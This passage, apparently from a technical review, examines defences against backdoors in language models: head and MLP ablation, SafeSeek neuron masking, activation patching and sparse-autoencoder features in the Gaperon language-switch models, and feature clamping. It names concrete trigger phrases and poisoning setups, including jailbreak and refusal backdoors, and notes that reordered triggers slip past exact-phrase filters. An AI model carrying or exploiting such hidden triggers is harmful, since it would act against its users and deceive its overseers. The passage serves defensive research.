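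Validation loss rose from 3.25 to 3.34, which means the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose by about 9%. Mean ablation raised the loss by the same amount, so most of the damage probably came from losing the original MLPs. Validation loss is a broad average, and Lamparth and Reuel did not test whether the edited model had become worse at any particular task.

The defender can find the directions without knowing the trigger, as long as some of the texts contain it. Choosing the factors is harder because the defender has to see how the model behaves on triggered prompts.

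Lamparth and Reuel also "freeze" modules in another sense, by keeping their weights fixed during fine-tuning on poisoned data. Fixing a single MLP this way kept the attack success rate (ASR) between 0.12 and 0.14 without increasing validation loss. It worked about equally well in layers 2, 13, 16 and 22, even though modules after layer 8 had mattered little in the finished model. This precaution is for developers who fine-tune a model on data they do not trust, and it cannot help someone who has already received a backdoored model.

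### Attention heads that follow the trigger

Attention heads are smaller targets than whole modules, and studies of BERT-style models suggest that some heads contribute to backdoors. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes heads whose attention drifts to the trigger. In a film review, one such head attends mainly to the word "brilliant", but when the trigger "entirely" is added, it attends to that word instead. Pruning the drifting heads improved the models' accuracy on triggered texts.

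*Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) presents PURE, a defence that prunes attention heads and normalises the attention weights. It is meant for users who fine-tune a downloaded model without knowing whether it has a trigger.

### Scoring heads one at a time

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible for the backdoors in two larger chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They planted three kinds of backdoor. One makes the model mislabel news articles, another makes it answer any request with a fixed refusal, and the third, a jailbreak, makes it comply with harmful requests.

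Their score measures how much a head can push the model towards the attacker's output when the trigger is absent. They first average the head's output over triggered inputs, at the last token of the input:

$$\bar a_h=\frac{1}{|D^p|}\sum_{x'\in D^p}a_h(x')$$

They then run the model on a clean input $x$, overwrite the head's output with $\bar a_h$ and record how much more likely the attacker's output $y'$ becomes:

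$$\text{score}(h)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[P(y'\mid x,\,a_h=\bar a_h)^{1/|y'|}-P(y'\mid x)^{1/|y'|}\Big]$$

The exponent corrects for the length of the output, $|y'|$ tokens, by converting the output's probability into an average per token. For example, if overwriting a head raises the probability of a two-token output from 0.01 to 0.09, the average per token rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the score is 0.2.

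A high score shows that a head can promote the attack, but the attack may not depend on it. To check, Yu and colleagues zeroed the highest-scoring heads on triggered inputs. The table gives the ASR in percent. The last column gives results for a second method, which subtracts a vector from the residual stream.

| Model and backdoor | No defence | 1 head zeroed | 8 heads zeroed | 32 heads zeroed | Vector subtracted |
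|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, mislabelling | 100.0 | 98.4 | 95.2 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 69.5 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2, jailbreak | 75.8 | 60.9 | 11.7 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5, mislabelling | 91.9 | 90.3 | 85.5 | 30.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 90.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5, jailbreak | 78.9 | 75.0 | 77.3 | 54.3 | 55.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, removing 32 attention heads, about 3% of the total, is enough to cut the attack success rate by over 90%. This held in only two of the six cases, both on Llama-2. Against the fixed-refusal backdoor on Qwen2.5, zeroing 32 heads worked slightly worse than zeroing eight.

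In the fixed-refusal attack on Llama-2, the heads that promoted the attack were not necessary for it. When the researchers overwrote one head's output on clean inputs, the average probability per token of the refusal rose by about 20%. Yet zeroing the 16 highest-scoring heads left the ASR at 98.4%, presumably because other heads or the MLPs can carry the trigger's effect without them. Scoring heads one at a time misses this kind of backup, which Shapley values account for in image classifiers.

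### Subtracting a backdoor vector

The second method adds up the average triggered outputs of the 32 highest-scoring heads to make a "backdoor vector", and subtracts it from the residual stream $r$ at the last token position in one layer:

$$V=\sum_{h\in\text{top }32}\bar a_h\qquad r'=r-V$$

In most cases, this lowered the ASR much more than zeroing the same heads did, although not for the jailbreak on Qwen2.5. Vectors built from randomly chosen heads lowered it by only 2 to 10 points. Adding the vector to clean inputs raised the ASR from zero to between 27% and 100%, so it can also switch the backdoor on. The vector had almost no effect in either direction after layer 27.

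The figures for the vector come from the layer with the lowest ASR, which a defender could find only by testing on triggered inputs. Calculating the scores also requires triggered inputs and the attacker's output. The method is therefore most useful to a defender who already knows the attack.

Subtracting the vector is steering rather than freezing, since it removes the same amount from every input, even if the trigger is absent. The vector also contains more than the trigger's effect, because $\bar a_h$ is the head's average output on triggered inputs, including whatever it normally contributes to ordinary text. Subtracting the head's average output on clean inputs from $\bar a_h$ would better isolate the trigger's effect.

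These are reasons to expect collateral damage, but Yu and colleagues did not measure the models' performance on clean inputs after either intervention. Under their ASR for the fixed refusal, an attack succeeds only if the answer contains the exact sentence the attacker chose, so a model that refused in slightly different words would count as repaired. For the jailbreak, an attack fails if the answer contains any phrase from a list of typical refusals, so a model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero.

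### Disrupting a single head

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) report much larger effects from single heads. They shrank the numbers that determine which tokens a head attends to, rather than zeroing its output. This makes the head attend equally to every token so far, so at the tenth token each of the ten positions gets a weight of one tenth. The head still passes information along, but it can no longer give the trigger extra weight.

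They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with the trigger "Current year 2024". Disrupting one head in the layer most important to the backdoor lowered the ASR by between 39.8% and 43.2%. For two other triggers that they planted themselves, the reductions ranged from 38.2% to 60.2%. Yu and colleagues used almost the same trigger phrase on the same model for their fixed-refusal backdoor, but zeroing one head had no effect. The two studies differ in how the backdoor was planted and in how they chose and disrupted the heads, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

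The narrow range for the first trigger is surprising. If one head carried the trigger's effect, disrupting it should reduce that effect far more than disrupting its neighbours. Similar reductions from different heads suggest that the layer as a whole is fragile, or that several heads have to work together.

A backdoor's location can also change. After Lin and colleagues planted the two new backdoors in the same model, the most important layer for the original trigger moved from layer 18 to layer 4. Disrupting one head there lowered the original trigger's ASR by 72% to 99%. A defender who had picked heads to freeze before this extra training would have picked them from the wrong layer.

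Lin and colleagues used these tests to study how backdoors work, and did not report clean accuracy for them. Their actual defence changes the model's weights. They plant known backdoors, which tend to merge with the unknown one, and then fine-tune the model to answer normally.

### Learning which units to remove

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as *Backdoor Attribution*, chooses the whole set of units at once instead of ranking heads separately. As in channel pruning, each unit has a mask value $m_u$ of either 1 (keep) or 0 (remove).

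In simplified form, the search for a repaired model minimises

$$L\big(G_m(x),G(x)\big)+L\big(G_m(\tau(x)),G(x)\big)+\lambda\sum_u(1-m_u)$$

where $G$ is the backdoored model, $G_m$ is the masked one and $\tau(x)$ is the input with the trigger added. The first term keeps the answers to clean inputs unchanged. The second makes the model answer a triggered input as it would answer the clean version, and the third discourages the removal of units.

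Gradient-based training cannot adjust a value that jumps between 0 and 1, so SafeSeek stores a continuous number for each unit. It rounds this number whenever the model runs, but calculates gradients as if it had not. Training the masks takes 100 examples and about half an hour. The defender has to know the trigger, because the second term requires matched clean and triggered inputs.

The main tests involved masking individual neurons in the attention modules and MLPs of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The triggers were an invented phrase for the refusal backdoor, the letters "cf" for the jailbreak and a poetic writing style for mislabelling. Each pair of figures in the table shows the results before and after masking. "New data" means inputs from a different dataset with the same kind of trigger. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8k is a set of school mathematics problems.

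| Model and backdoor | Neurons removed | ASR | ASR on new data | MMLU | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, refusal | 0.42% | 100 / 0.0% | 100 / 0.4% | 68.8 / 67.2% | 72.5 / 72.0% |
| Llama-3.1, jailbreak | 0.13% | 90.6 / 5.5% | 96.1 / 5.5% | 69.4 / 67.9% | 72.6 / 70.9% |
| Llama-3.1, mislabelling | 0.14% | 100 / 15.2% | 100 / 30.1% | 69.7 / 66.4% | 73.8 / 73.3% |
| Qwen3, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8 / 1.2% | 99.6 / 5.5% | 75.5 / 75.7% | 80.3 / 86.3% |
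| Qwen3, jailbreak | 0.13% | 85.6 / 6.3% | 89.5 / 6.3% | 76.1 / 74.6% | 86.1 / 82.8% |
| Qwen3, mislabelling | 0.08% | 100 / 10.9% | 100 / 6.6% | 77.2 / 76.3% | 88.9 / 86.5% |

SafeSeek lowered the ASR in every case, usually with small losses on the two benchmarks. It was weakest against the poetic style on Llama-3.1, where almost a third of attacks on new data still succeeded.

Scores sometimes fell further on ordinary requests than on the benchmarks. Yu and colleagues scored the answers to these requests with ROUGE, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference. On clean instructions similar to the training data, the score fell from 80.2 to 72.1 for the refusal backdoor on Llama-3.1, and from 92.9 to 82.5 for the jailbreak on Qwen3. Different wording is not necessarily worse, but the benchmarks alone would not have shown this change.

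On triggered inputs, the same measure shows whether the model gives a useful answer again. For the refusal backdoor on Llama-3.1, the score rose from 2.9 to 52.7, close to the 50.1 scored by the model without a backdoor.

### Why a head or an MLP is a coarse target

SafeSeek can also mask whole heads, which allows a direct comparison of targets. The next table covers the refusal backdoor on Llama-3.1.

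| Units masked | Share removed | ASR / ASR on new data | MMLU | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% / 100% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| Neurons | 0.42% | 0.0% / 0.4% | 67.2% | 72.0% |
| Heads | 3.61% | 6.6% / 14.4% | 68.1% | 72.9% |
| Heads and neurons | 1.37% of heads, 0.59% of neurons | 0.8% / 1.6% | 67.5% | 65.1% |
| Neurons, without rounding during training | 0.10% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 25.9% | 0.0% |

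In the last row, the ASR is zero only because the model had broken down. It could no longer solve any of the mathematics problems, and its MMLU score was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Masking only attention heads removed about 37 of the model's 1,024 heads and lowered the ASR much further than zeroing 32 heads did for the similar backdoor on Llama-2. The models and triggers differ, but choosing the heads together probably helped. Masking heads also left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, so removing whole heads does not always cause obvious damage. But more attacks succeeded than with masked neurons, particularly on new data.

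Part of the difficulty is that a head does several jobs. Its output on a triggered input can be written roughly as

$$a_h=a_h^{\text{normal}}+a_h^{\text{trigger}}$$

A defender wants to remove only the second part, but zeroing the head removes both. Zeroing an MLP causes the same problem on a larger scale, because an MLP processes every token the model reads. Removing the first-layer MLP from GPT-2 Medium stopped the toxic text but also left the model unable to produce coherent text.

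*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found direct evidence that a backdoor shares attention heads with normal language processing in the Gaperon models, where the trigger switches the language of the output. The researchers listed the heads most involved in processing the trigger and those that normally encode the output language. Between 18% and 43% of all the heads listed were on both lists. If each list had 20 heads, this would mean that between 6 and 12 were shared.

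Even SafeSeek's neurons are less specialised than the paper suggests. Its second mask is meant to isolate a small set of units that can run the backdoor alone. For the refusal backdoor on Llama-3.1, this set held 1.7% of the units and reproduced the attack on every triggered input. Yu and colleagues report that the units shared by this set and the repaired model also make up 1.70% of the total. Nearly all of the set therefore remains active after the repair, although they describe it as separate from the model's normal abilities. The repair stops the attack by removing a few other neurons. Sparse-autoencoder features are a finer target, because changing one does not switch off the units that produce it.

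## The Gaperon models: finding the feature that carries a trigger

Three 2026 studies by overlapping teams at the French research institute Inria traced one backdoor to attention heads and, at a finer level, to individual SAE features. They used Gaperon, a family of open French-English language models with a harmless backdoor. The Latin phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes them continue in German.

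Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025, *Gaperon*) planted the backdoor during pretraining. They trained models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. For each trigger phrase, they mixed in 25,600 English samples that switch language right after the phrase, and each model saw each sample only once. They tested the models on 1,000 new documents. The French phrase worked on 91.2% of them in the smallest model, 98.9% in the 8B model and 99.3% in the largest. The German phrase did almost as well at every size.

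A language switch is convenient to study because software can identify the output language and nobody has to train a harmful model. The researchers also know the trigger, which a real defender usually does not.

### Activation patching

To find the parts of a model that carry the trigger's effect, the researchers used activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, use three runs:

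1. Run the model on an English text followed by the trigger, and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on the same text with the trigger corrupted, so that it continues in English.
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite one component's output with the value stored in the first.

If the third run moves the prediction towards French, the component carries some of the trigger's effect. Kulumba and colleagues measure this with the logit difference, $LD$. This is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English tokens, at the last position in the input. The recovery is the share of the trigger's effect that the patch restores:

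$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{triggered}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}\times 100\%$$

The median logit difference was about 5.5 with the trigger and about −0.9 when the researchers replaced the trigger's tokens with random noise. A patch that raised it from −0.9 to 3.1 would recover 4.0 points of the 6.4-point gap, or 62.5%.

Patching also works in the opposite direction, by writing a corrupted value into a triggered run. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), restoring a value tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting it tests whether the component is necessary. The second test is closer to what a defender does, since the defender also overrides a value while the trigger is present.

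Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different ways of corrupting the input and measuring the output could lead to different conclusions about which components matter.

### Triggers that reuse ordinary language heads

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines whether the triggers use their own components or the ones that normally determine the output language. To find the heads that respond to a trigger, it compares the real phrase with ten made-up Latin phrases of the same length in tokens. It averages each head's output over texts with the real phrase, substitutes that average into runs with a made-up one, and measures how much more likely the first token of the French or German continuation becomes.

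To find the heads that handle language in general, the researchers compared English contexts with French, German, Italian or Spanish ones, all without the trigger, and patched the heads in the same way.

They took the ten strongest heads from each test. The two lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model size and the trigger, which is the 18% to 43% overlap mentioned in the previous section. Two random lists would overlap by less than 1% on average. The models also used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, as for French and German. The heads are therefore part of the models' normal language processing and not a product of the poisoning.

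This overlap makes the heads poor candidates for freezing. Removing these heads raised perplexity on German continuations more than removing random heads did, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. A defender who removed the shared heads to stop the German trigger would therefore also make the model worse at ordinary German.

Removing the shared heads had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models, even after the trigger. The researchers suggest that the models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to produce it. If so, removing the heads would leave the French backdoor working.

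### The path of the French trigger

Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through Gaperon-8B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. The trigger's three words take up nine tokens. Information from all nine has to reach the last one, because the model predicts the next token from the residual stream at that position.

Attention heads bring this information together in layers 3 to 7. When the researchers restored the last token's residual stream one layer at a time, recovery rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the trigger's effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for only 20% to 25%, so zeroing one or two heads is unlikely to stop the trigger.

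The heads seem to assemble each word first and then combine the words in a way that depends little on their order. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its normal order and at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders. Reversing the words completely lowered the rate to 69.8%. But when the researchers scrambled the nine tokens across word boundaries, the model preferred French on just 12% of prompts. An input filter that blocked only the exact phrase would miss the reordered versions, most of which work almost as well.

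From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal remains at the last token, but a defender looking for signs of French could easily miss it. At each layer, Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the residual stream whether the text is French or English. The probes correctly classified ordinary French text at every layer. For triggered text, the predicted probability of French was near zero through most of the middle and late layers, even though corrupting the residual stream in those layers stopped the switch.

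The researchers describe the signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's normal direction for French. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the probes miss the signal. They calculated the French direction from 30 pairs of sentences, and the pairs gave such different directions in layers 16 to 29 that the model had no clear French direction there. The researchers acknowledge this and rely mainly on their patching results.

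In layer 31, the MLP converts the hidden signal into higher scores for French tokens. Restoring this MLP's output alone recovered about 63% of the trigger's effect. The attention module in layer 17 made the next-largest contribution, at 22%, but this varied widely between prompts. In preliminary tests, zeroing that module did not reliably weaken the trigger.

The final MLP has a large effect, but zeroing it would probably interfere with normal French too. Kulumba and colleagues found that it processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way.

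### A bottleneck at one position

If the signal passes through a single position, a defender could try to block it there. In triggered runs, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last trigger token with its value from a corrupted run, one layer at a time. They report the result as mitigation, which is 100% minus recovery.

With random noise as the corruption, mitigation exceeded 100% at every layer, meaning the output was even less French than when the researchers corrupted the whole trigger. They also tried replacing the trigger's tokens with common English words such as "the" and "of". Mitigation was then about 95% at the three layers they tested (5, 15 and 31).

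Replacing the residual stream at the last position in the final layer would stop almost any behaviour, because the model predicts the next token from that position. The result at layer 5 is more informative, since later attention heads could have read the trigger again from the other eight tokens. The high mitigation there shows that they did not rebuild much of the signal.

From layer 28 onwards, corrupting all of the other eight positions had almost no effect. Corrupting the ninth as well raised mitigation to about 108%.

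Overwriting this position stops the trigger but also removes information the model needs to continue the text sensibly. Six of the ten outputs checked with noise corruption contained degenerate text such as repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags. The researchers warn that any type of corruption they use at the last trigger position can produce nonsense. They did not measure the damage on a larger set of prompts.

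The choice of corruption also affected some of the earlier measurements. Restoring the residual stream in layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when the corruption used noise, but 47% when it used common words. Noise probably disrupted the other trigger positions so badly that the next few layers could not use the restored value. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

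### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

The residual stream at the bottleneck contains 4,096 numbers, and a defender wants to change only the part that carries the trigger. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate that part by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of the 1.5B and 8B models.

To find candidate features, they compared three kinds of text:

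- 5,000 English prompts followed by the trigger
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate English into the target language
- 100,000 samples from the pretraining data, with any triggered text removed

Without the translation requests, the researchers could mistake a feature that responds to French in general for a trigger feature, because both would be active when the trigger causes a switch to French.

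They scored each feature by how well it separated the last trigger token from the tokens in the other two sets. Precision $P$ is the share of the feature's activations that come from triggered prompts, and recall $R$ is the share of triggered prompts that activate it. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A feature needs both high recall and high precision to get a high F1 score. One attention feature in layer 15 was active on 99.4% of French-triggered prompts, but only 21.3% of its activations came from those prompts, so its F1 score was 0.35.

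Antoun and colleagues call a feature a detector if it has a high F1 score. They call it a causal handle only if zeroing it on triggered prompts stops the language switch or steering with it causes the switch on clean prompts. A feature has to be both to count as a candidate for part of the trigger mechanism.

For the zeroing test, they took up to ten of the features with the highest F1 scores and zeroed them together on 100 triggered prompts. The model then generated up to 64 tokens, and a language-identification program classified the output.

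### Results at layer 15

The clearest results came from layer 15 of the 8B model, with SAEs whose training data contained about 1% triggered examples. Each row in the table describes one SAE. "SAE intact" means the researchers inserted the SAE without zeroing any features. The last column shows how often steering with the best feature made the model switch language on clean prompts.

| Trigger and location | Best F1 | Target language, SAE intact | Target language, features zeroed | Switch caused by steering |
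|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention | 1.000 | 97% | 100% | 1% |
| French, MLP | 1.000 | 99% | 98% | 1% |
| French, residual stream | 0.999 | 82% | 3% | 89% |
| German, attention | 1.000 | 93% | 96% | 0% |
| German, MLP | 1.000 | 94% | 90% | 0% |
| German, residual stream | 0.999 | 92% | 0% | 0% |

The attention SAE had a feature that detected the French trigger perfectly, but zeroing the SAE's top features did nothing to stop the switch. Such a feature could still be used to flag the trigger. Only the residual-stream features gave a defender real control over the behaviour, which fits the earlier finding that the signal travels through the residual stream at the last token.

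After zeroing, 89% of outputs returned to English for the French trigger and 97% for the German one. This is a better sign than a low ASR alone, although a language label does not show whether the text makes sense.

Zeroing the single most effective feature lowered the French rate by 67 points, compared with 79 points for zeroing the whole set. For German, the reductions were 90 and 92 points.

These are the best results from a large search, so a typical SAE would probably do worse. A residual-stream SAE with four times as many features reduced the French rate from 89% to 28%, though it still reduced the German rate from 92% to 0%. Some SAEs of a second type, Matryoshka BatchTopK, detected the French trigger perfectly at layer 15, but none lowered the French rate by more than 6 percentage points in a valid test.

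Zeroing residual-stream features could also suppress the triggers in the smallest model. In a test of successive layers, this lowered the French rate by at least 80 points in layers 2 to 8. The largest reduction for German was 68 points, in layer 11.

The two triggers partly share features. In the smaller of the two residual-stream SAEs, the same feature was the best detector for both phrases. In the 8B model, the researchers could compare the triggers in 27 layers, and 13 of those had at least one feature that detected both well. They found no shared features in the smallest model. The three-way comparison cannot distinguish a feature for the French phrase from one for both phrases, because it includes no prompts with the other trigger.

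### Why zeroing failed at layer 31

The same approach failed in the last layer. With the SAE inserted at layer 31, 71% of triggered prompts produced French, and 77% did after the researchers zeroed the selected features. Steering with those features caused a switch on at most 3% of clean prompts.

By this point, the final MLP has turned the trigger's signal into a preference for French words. The best feature in layer 31 was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from triggered prompts. It mostly promoted common French words, so it was probably a sign that the output was already going to be in French.

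A method of finding important features that takes less compute would have been misleading here. Antoun and colleagues estimated each feature's influence by multiplying its value by the gradient of the difference between French and English scores. This ranked all three selected features in layer 31 among the most influential on most prompts, yet zeroing them did not stop the trigger. A defender therefore has to test the intervention even when a gradient method ranks a feature as important.

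### When the SAE itself suppresses the trigger

An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so inserting one can weaken a backdoor before the defender changes any features. In their zeroing tests, Antoun and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and did not add back the reconstruction error, so any part of the trigger's signal that the SAE failed to reproduce was lost.

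This happened with two of their four residual-stream SAEs at layer 15. Both had features that detected the French trigger perfectly, but inserting either SAE with all its features intact was enough to reduce the French rate to 0%. Someone who measured only the original model and the model with features zeroed would have concluded that those features controlled the backdoor.

To avoid this mistake, the researchers compared the zeroed model with the same model running the intact SAE. They counted a result as valid only if at least half of triggered prompts still produced the target language with the SAE intact. The drop was then

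$$\text{drop}=\max\big(0,\;r_{\text{SAE}}-r_{\text{zeroed}}\big)$$

where $r$ is the share of triggered prompts that switch. For the best French result, this is 82% minus 3%, or 79 points.

The rule excludes the most misleading cases, but even the best SAE's reconstruction had probably removed some of the trigger's effect. The French rate with that SAE inserted was 82%, whereas Godey and colleagues measured 98.9% for the original model on different prompts. Adding the reconstruction error back would protect the model's normal behaviour but could also restore any part of the trigger's signal that the SAE had missed, so the 3% French rate may be too optimistic for a defence that does this.

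### Training the SAE without the trigger

A defender who does not know the trigger cannot add triggered examples to the SAE's training data, and the amount of triggered data made a large difference. When triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the training data instead of 1%, the largest drop at layer 15 was 38 points for French and only 5 points for German, though the German drop at layer 26 was still 62 points.

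Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on data with no triggered examples. At layer 15, the residual-stream SAEs whose features were best at steering failed the validity rule. Inserting them reduced the French rate to 16% and the German rate to 0%, even with no features zeroed.

The test was valid at layer 26. Zeroing residual-stream features there lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German.

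The test also gave the defender more help than a blind audit would. The SAEs were trained without the trigger, but the researchers used triggered prompts to choose which features to zero. A defender without such prompts would need another way to find those features. Even with triggered prompts, the features would not have been easy to spot, because the best French detector at layer 26 had an F1 score of only 0.17.

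At layer 15, steering with a residual-stream feature from an SAE trained without the trigger produced German on 93% of clean prompts. In the earlier layer-by-layer tests with triggered training data, steering almost never made the models write German. Antoun and colleagues suggested that this was because German made up less than 1% of the pretraining data. The layer 15 result complicates that explanation, because it shows that the model can switch to German when steered in the right direction. The other SAEs may have failed to find that direction.

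### Clean text and larger models

Antoun and colleagues did not measure how zeroing affects clean text. All 100 prompts in each zeroing test contained the trigger, so it is unknown whether the repaired model could still translate into French, write ordinary French or continue English text as well as before. The translation requests they had already collected would have made a useful test.

The best French feature in the most successful SAE had a precision of 99.8%, which implies about ten false alarms in the control set. Zeroing that feature alone, with the reconstruction error added back, should rarely change the model's behaviour on clean text. However, the second-best feature had a precision of 48.7% and was active on clean text thousands of times, so zeroing both could disrupt the model's behaviour there more.

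The method has not yet worked on the largest Gaperon model, the 24B. The researchers tried to train SAEs at several of its layers, but training did not reliably converge, and the compute required limited further attempts. They describe these negative results as preliminary. Kulumba and colleagues traced the path of the French trigger only in the 8B model. Of the three studies' main results, only the finding that triggers share heads with normal language processing covers all three model sizes.

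Retraining the same models has given promising results with less need to locate the backdoor. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, trained Gaperon-8B to ignore one language trigger by showing it text in which the trigger appeared but the language did not change. After 20 training steps, the other language trigger had stopped working too. They report that this kind of training did not harm performance on standard benchmarks.

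This approach changes the weights and requires the defender to know at least one trigger. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant a trigger and then remove it, hoping this also removes an attacker's unknown trigger. Every trigger in their tests consisted of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore that pattern. It is unclear whether the method would also remove a backdoor with a very different trigger, such as a style of writing.

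## Clamping sparse features to a clean model's values

Zeroing a feature works well if the feature is active only when the trigger is present, which was nearly true of the best detectors in the Gaperon models. It does damage if the feature is also needed for normal behaviour, and it is useless if the trigger works by switching a feature off. Zeng and colleagues instead tried clamping suspicious SAE features to the values a clean model produces.

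The experiments covered 54 combinations of model, dataset, trigger and poisoning method. The models were the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The triggers were a rare word, an ordinary phrase and a sentence style, each planted by both dirty-label and clean-label poisoning. Two of the datasets, AG News (four news topics) and SST-2 (film reviews labelled positive or negative), are classification tasks. The third, LLM-LAT, tests safety behaviour, so the attacker's "label" there is a way of responding.

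### Two models and two kinds of input

The analysis compares a clean model with a poisoned one, and gives each of them both a clean input and its triggered version. This produces four conditions:

| | Clean input | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | CC | CT |
| Poisoned model | PC | PT |

In each condition, Zeng and colleagues measure the margin $g$, which is the model's score for the attacker's target label minus its score for the original label. They then split the total shift, $g^{PT}-g^{CC}$, into three parts:

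$$\underbrace{(g^{CT}-g^{CC})}_{\text{trigger}}+\underbrace{(g^{PC}-g^{CC})}_{\text{weights}}+\underbrace{(g^{PT}-g^{PC})-(g^{CT}-g^{CC})}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The interaction term is the part of the shift that appears only when a poisoned model receives a triggered input. The next table shows the three parts for dirty-label attacks on Gemma with AG News.

| Trigger | Total shift | Trigger | Weights | Interaction |
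|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 27.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 23.5 |
| Phrase | 18.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| Style | 15.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 |

The interaction term accounts for 87% to 97% of the shift. This follows almost directly from what a backdoor is. The trigger has little effect on a clean model, and a well-hidden backdoor barely changes how the model handles clean inputs, so the other two terms have to be small. The comparison is more informative for individual features.

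In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) had used the same four conditions to study whole layers. They measured how similar a model's internal vectors were from one layer to the next. Triggered inputs disrupted this similarity in the early and middle layers of a backdoored Llama-2-7B, while it stayed stable in a clean model. A defender can learn from this roughly which layers to examine, but not what to change in them.

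### Four roles for a feature

To connect features to the margin, Zeng and colleagues estimate how much each one adds to it:

$$\text{Attr}_i=z_i\,\big(W_{\text{dec}}[i]\cdot d\big)$$

Here $z_i$ and $W_{\text{dec}}[i]$ are the feature's value and direction, as before, and $d$ is the direction that raises the target label's score relative to the original label's. They rank features by how much this quantity changes between CC and PT, and keep about 60 per model. The estimate covers a feature's direct effect on the final scores but not its effect through later layers. In the Gaperon models, a similar shortcut picked out features that did not control the trigger, so highly ranked features still need to be tested.

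Each selected feature then gets one of four roles, based on its average value in the four conditions. With the default settings, and a small allowance for noise, the rules are:

- An interaction feature is more than twice as strong in PT as in any other condition.
- A weight-modified feature is more than twice as strong in the poisoned model as in the clean one, with or without the trigger.
- A suppressed feature is close to zero in PT but clearly active in the other conditions.
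- A mixed feature is one that fits none of these descriptions.

The paper gives an example of each from Gemma on AG News:

| Feature | Role | CC | CT | PC | PT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f117312 | Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| f70759 | Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| f22694 | Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| f837 | Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

Zeroing f117312 would remove the trigger's effect on it and barely change how the model processes clean inputs, because the feature is almost inactive on them. Zeroing f70759 would remove the excess of about 24 that the trigger adds, but also the feature's normal activation, which averages 28.7 on clean text. A cap could remove part of the excess. However, because 28.7 is an average, the feature must exceed it on some clean texts, and a cap high enough to leave those texts unaffected would also leave some of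 the trigger's effect in place.

Neither zeroing nor capping can repair f22694. The trigger switches this feature off, so a defender has to raise it from 0 to about 13 to 15, and both operations would leave it at 0. This matters because f22694 contributed 5.47 points to the margin, more than any of the other three examples. It presumably supports the correct label, so losing it helps the attack. Mean ablation could restore it, but would set it to the same value on every text, including texts where it should be off.

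A defender can tell that f837's value is abnormal only by comparing it with the value in a clean model. Within the poisoned model, f837 is 9.5 without the trigger and 9.8 with it, so comparing clean and triggered inputs would barely reveal a difference.

### How the poisoning method changes the mix

Interaction features were the largest group in all 27 dirty-label settings, and mixed features were the largest in all 27 clean-label settings. The table shows each role's share of the selected features.

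| Role | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 47.0% | 20.8% |
| Suppressed | 25.5% | 20.9% |
| Mixed | 19.3% | 45.9% |
| Weight-modified | 8.3% | 12.3% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that dirty-label training builds a fairly separate mechanism for the trigger, while clean-label training attaches the trigger to features the model already uses. This fits how the two methods work, because the label in a dirty-label example contradicts the text, so the model has to learn something new to predict it. In a clean-label example, the text already supports the label, and the trigger can strengthen the features the text activates.

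But "mixed" covers every feature that doesn't fit the other categories, so a large share of mixed features is weaker evidence for this account than it seems. If the trigger had reduced f22694 to 5 instead of 0, the rule would have classified the feature as mixed, even though the trigger would still have been suppressing it.

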